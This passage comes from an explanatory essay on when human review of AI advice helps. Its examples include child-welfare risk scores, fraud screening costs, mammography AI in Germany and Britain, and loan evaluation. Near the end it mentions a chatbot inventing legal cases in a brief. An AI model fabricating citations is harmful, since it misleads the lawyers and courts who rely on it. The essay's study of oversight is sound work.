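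Because of the fault, the software often treated existing records as missing. Workers could see those records and knew what the caller had said, so these errors may have been easier to catch than most. A "wrong" score here means only that the software displayed the wrong number, and the right number could still have been a poor estimate of the child's risk.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children. Teams of social workers could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The tool did not change the overall share of children they investigated, or make them investigate more of those with high scores. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to it.

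The workers apparently benefited from the score without following it closely. It summarised each family's history, and their notes suggest that they then paid more attention to who had custody and what had changed recently. The tool's designers had deliberately left the current allegation out of the score, so the workers always had information that the score didn't include.

Workers' overrides also seem to have improved. Among children with the highest score whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool but only 0.1 above with it, a difference that is borderline significant. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than workers with the tool. The researchers couldn't test full automation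 directly, partly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score.

### When accepting errors costs more

Most of these comparisons treat every mistake of the same kind as equally bad. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 payments, ten of which are fraudulent and would cost a bank €50,000 each. A reviewer stops four of the frauds but also blocks 200 honest payments, which costs €20 each in delays. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 97.9%, yet the reviewer saves the bank €196,000. Accepting the AI's wrong advice on the other six frauds costs €300,000, while rejecting its right advice 200 times costs €4,000.

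The reviewer blocks 50 honest payments for every fraud stopped, so reviewing pays as long as a fraud costs more than 50 times as much as a delay, leaving aside the reviewer's wages. The same calculation helps to make sense of the evidence from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports what happened when radiologists in Germany used an AI that labelled some scans normal and warned them if they were about to dismiss a suspicious one. The figures for 260,739 examinations were:

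| | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists accepted the AI's warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Scan went to further review although the AI had labelled it normal | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

Accepting the AI's warnings led to fewer than two unnecessary recalls for each cancer found, whereas overriding its all-clears led to about 94. The overrides were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Some people would say it is, since a recall usually means further tests and worry, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 warnings, and any cancers missed as a result would count as losses from underreliance.

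In a British breast-screening study, overriding proposed recalls mostly prevented false alarms. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two human readers with an AI on past scans from 45,602 women. Depending on the clinic, a pair of arbitrators reviewed either disagreements or all proposed recalls. They reduced the share of cancer-free women recalled from 11.8% to 3.2%, which spared about 3,900 women a false alarm. They also rejected recalls for about 117 women who had cancer or developed it within roughly three years. They therefore prevented about 33 false alarms for each of these women, although the totals include recalls proposed only by the human reader.

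The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had flagged, 80 of which the original screening had also missed. Following the AI might have led to earlier treatment for some of these women. But in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had not marked it correctly. A recall might not have found those cancers, so rejecting technically right advice may sometimes have made no difference.

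Overreliance also matters more when an AI fails on a kind of case that people can recognise, because high average accuracy is no reason to follow it on those cases. On the tissue samples that Vicente and Matute's AI always got wrong, nearly all of people's errors came from following it. People can recognise some AI errors in practice too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A clinic could use such figures to decide where readers should look hardest.

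In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which seeing an algorithm's reasons helped loan evaluators notice when those reasons contradicted one another. They didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better times to do it. As a result, they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

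Finally, some people work with an AI specifically to catch its failures. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's brief for invented cases may lose a few minutes by doubting a real one, but could face a penalty for missing a fake. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people can make sense even when the AI is more accurate on average, if those people prevent rare but very serious errors. The AI's accuracy is a misleading standard for such a reviewer, because someone who approves everything will match it exactly without catching a single mistake.
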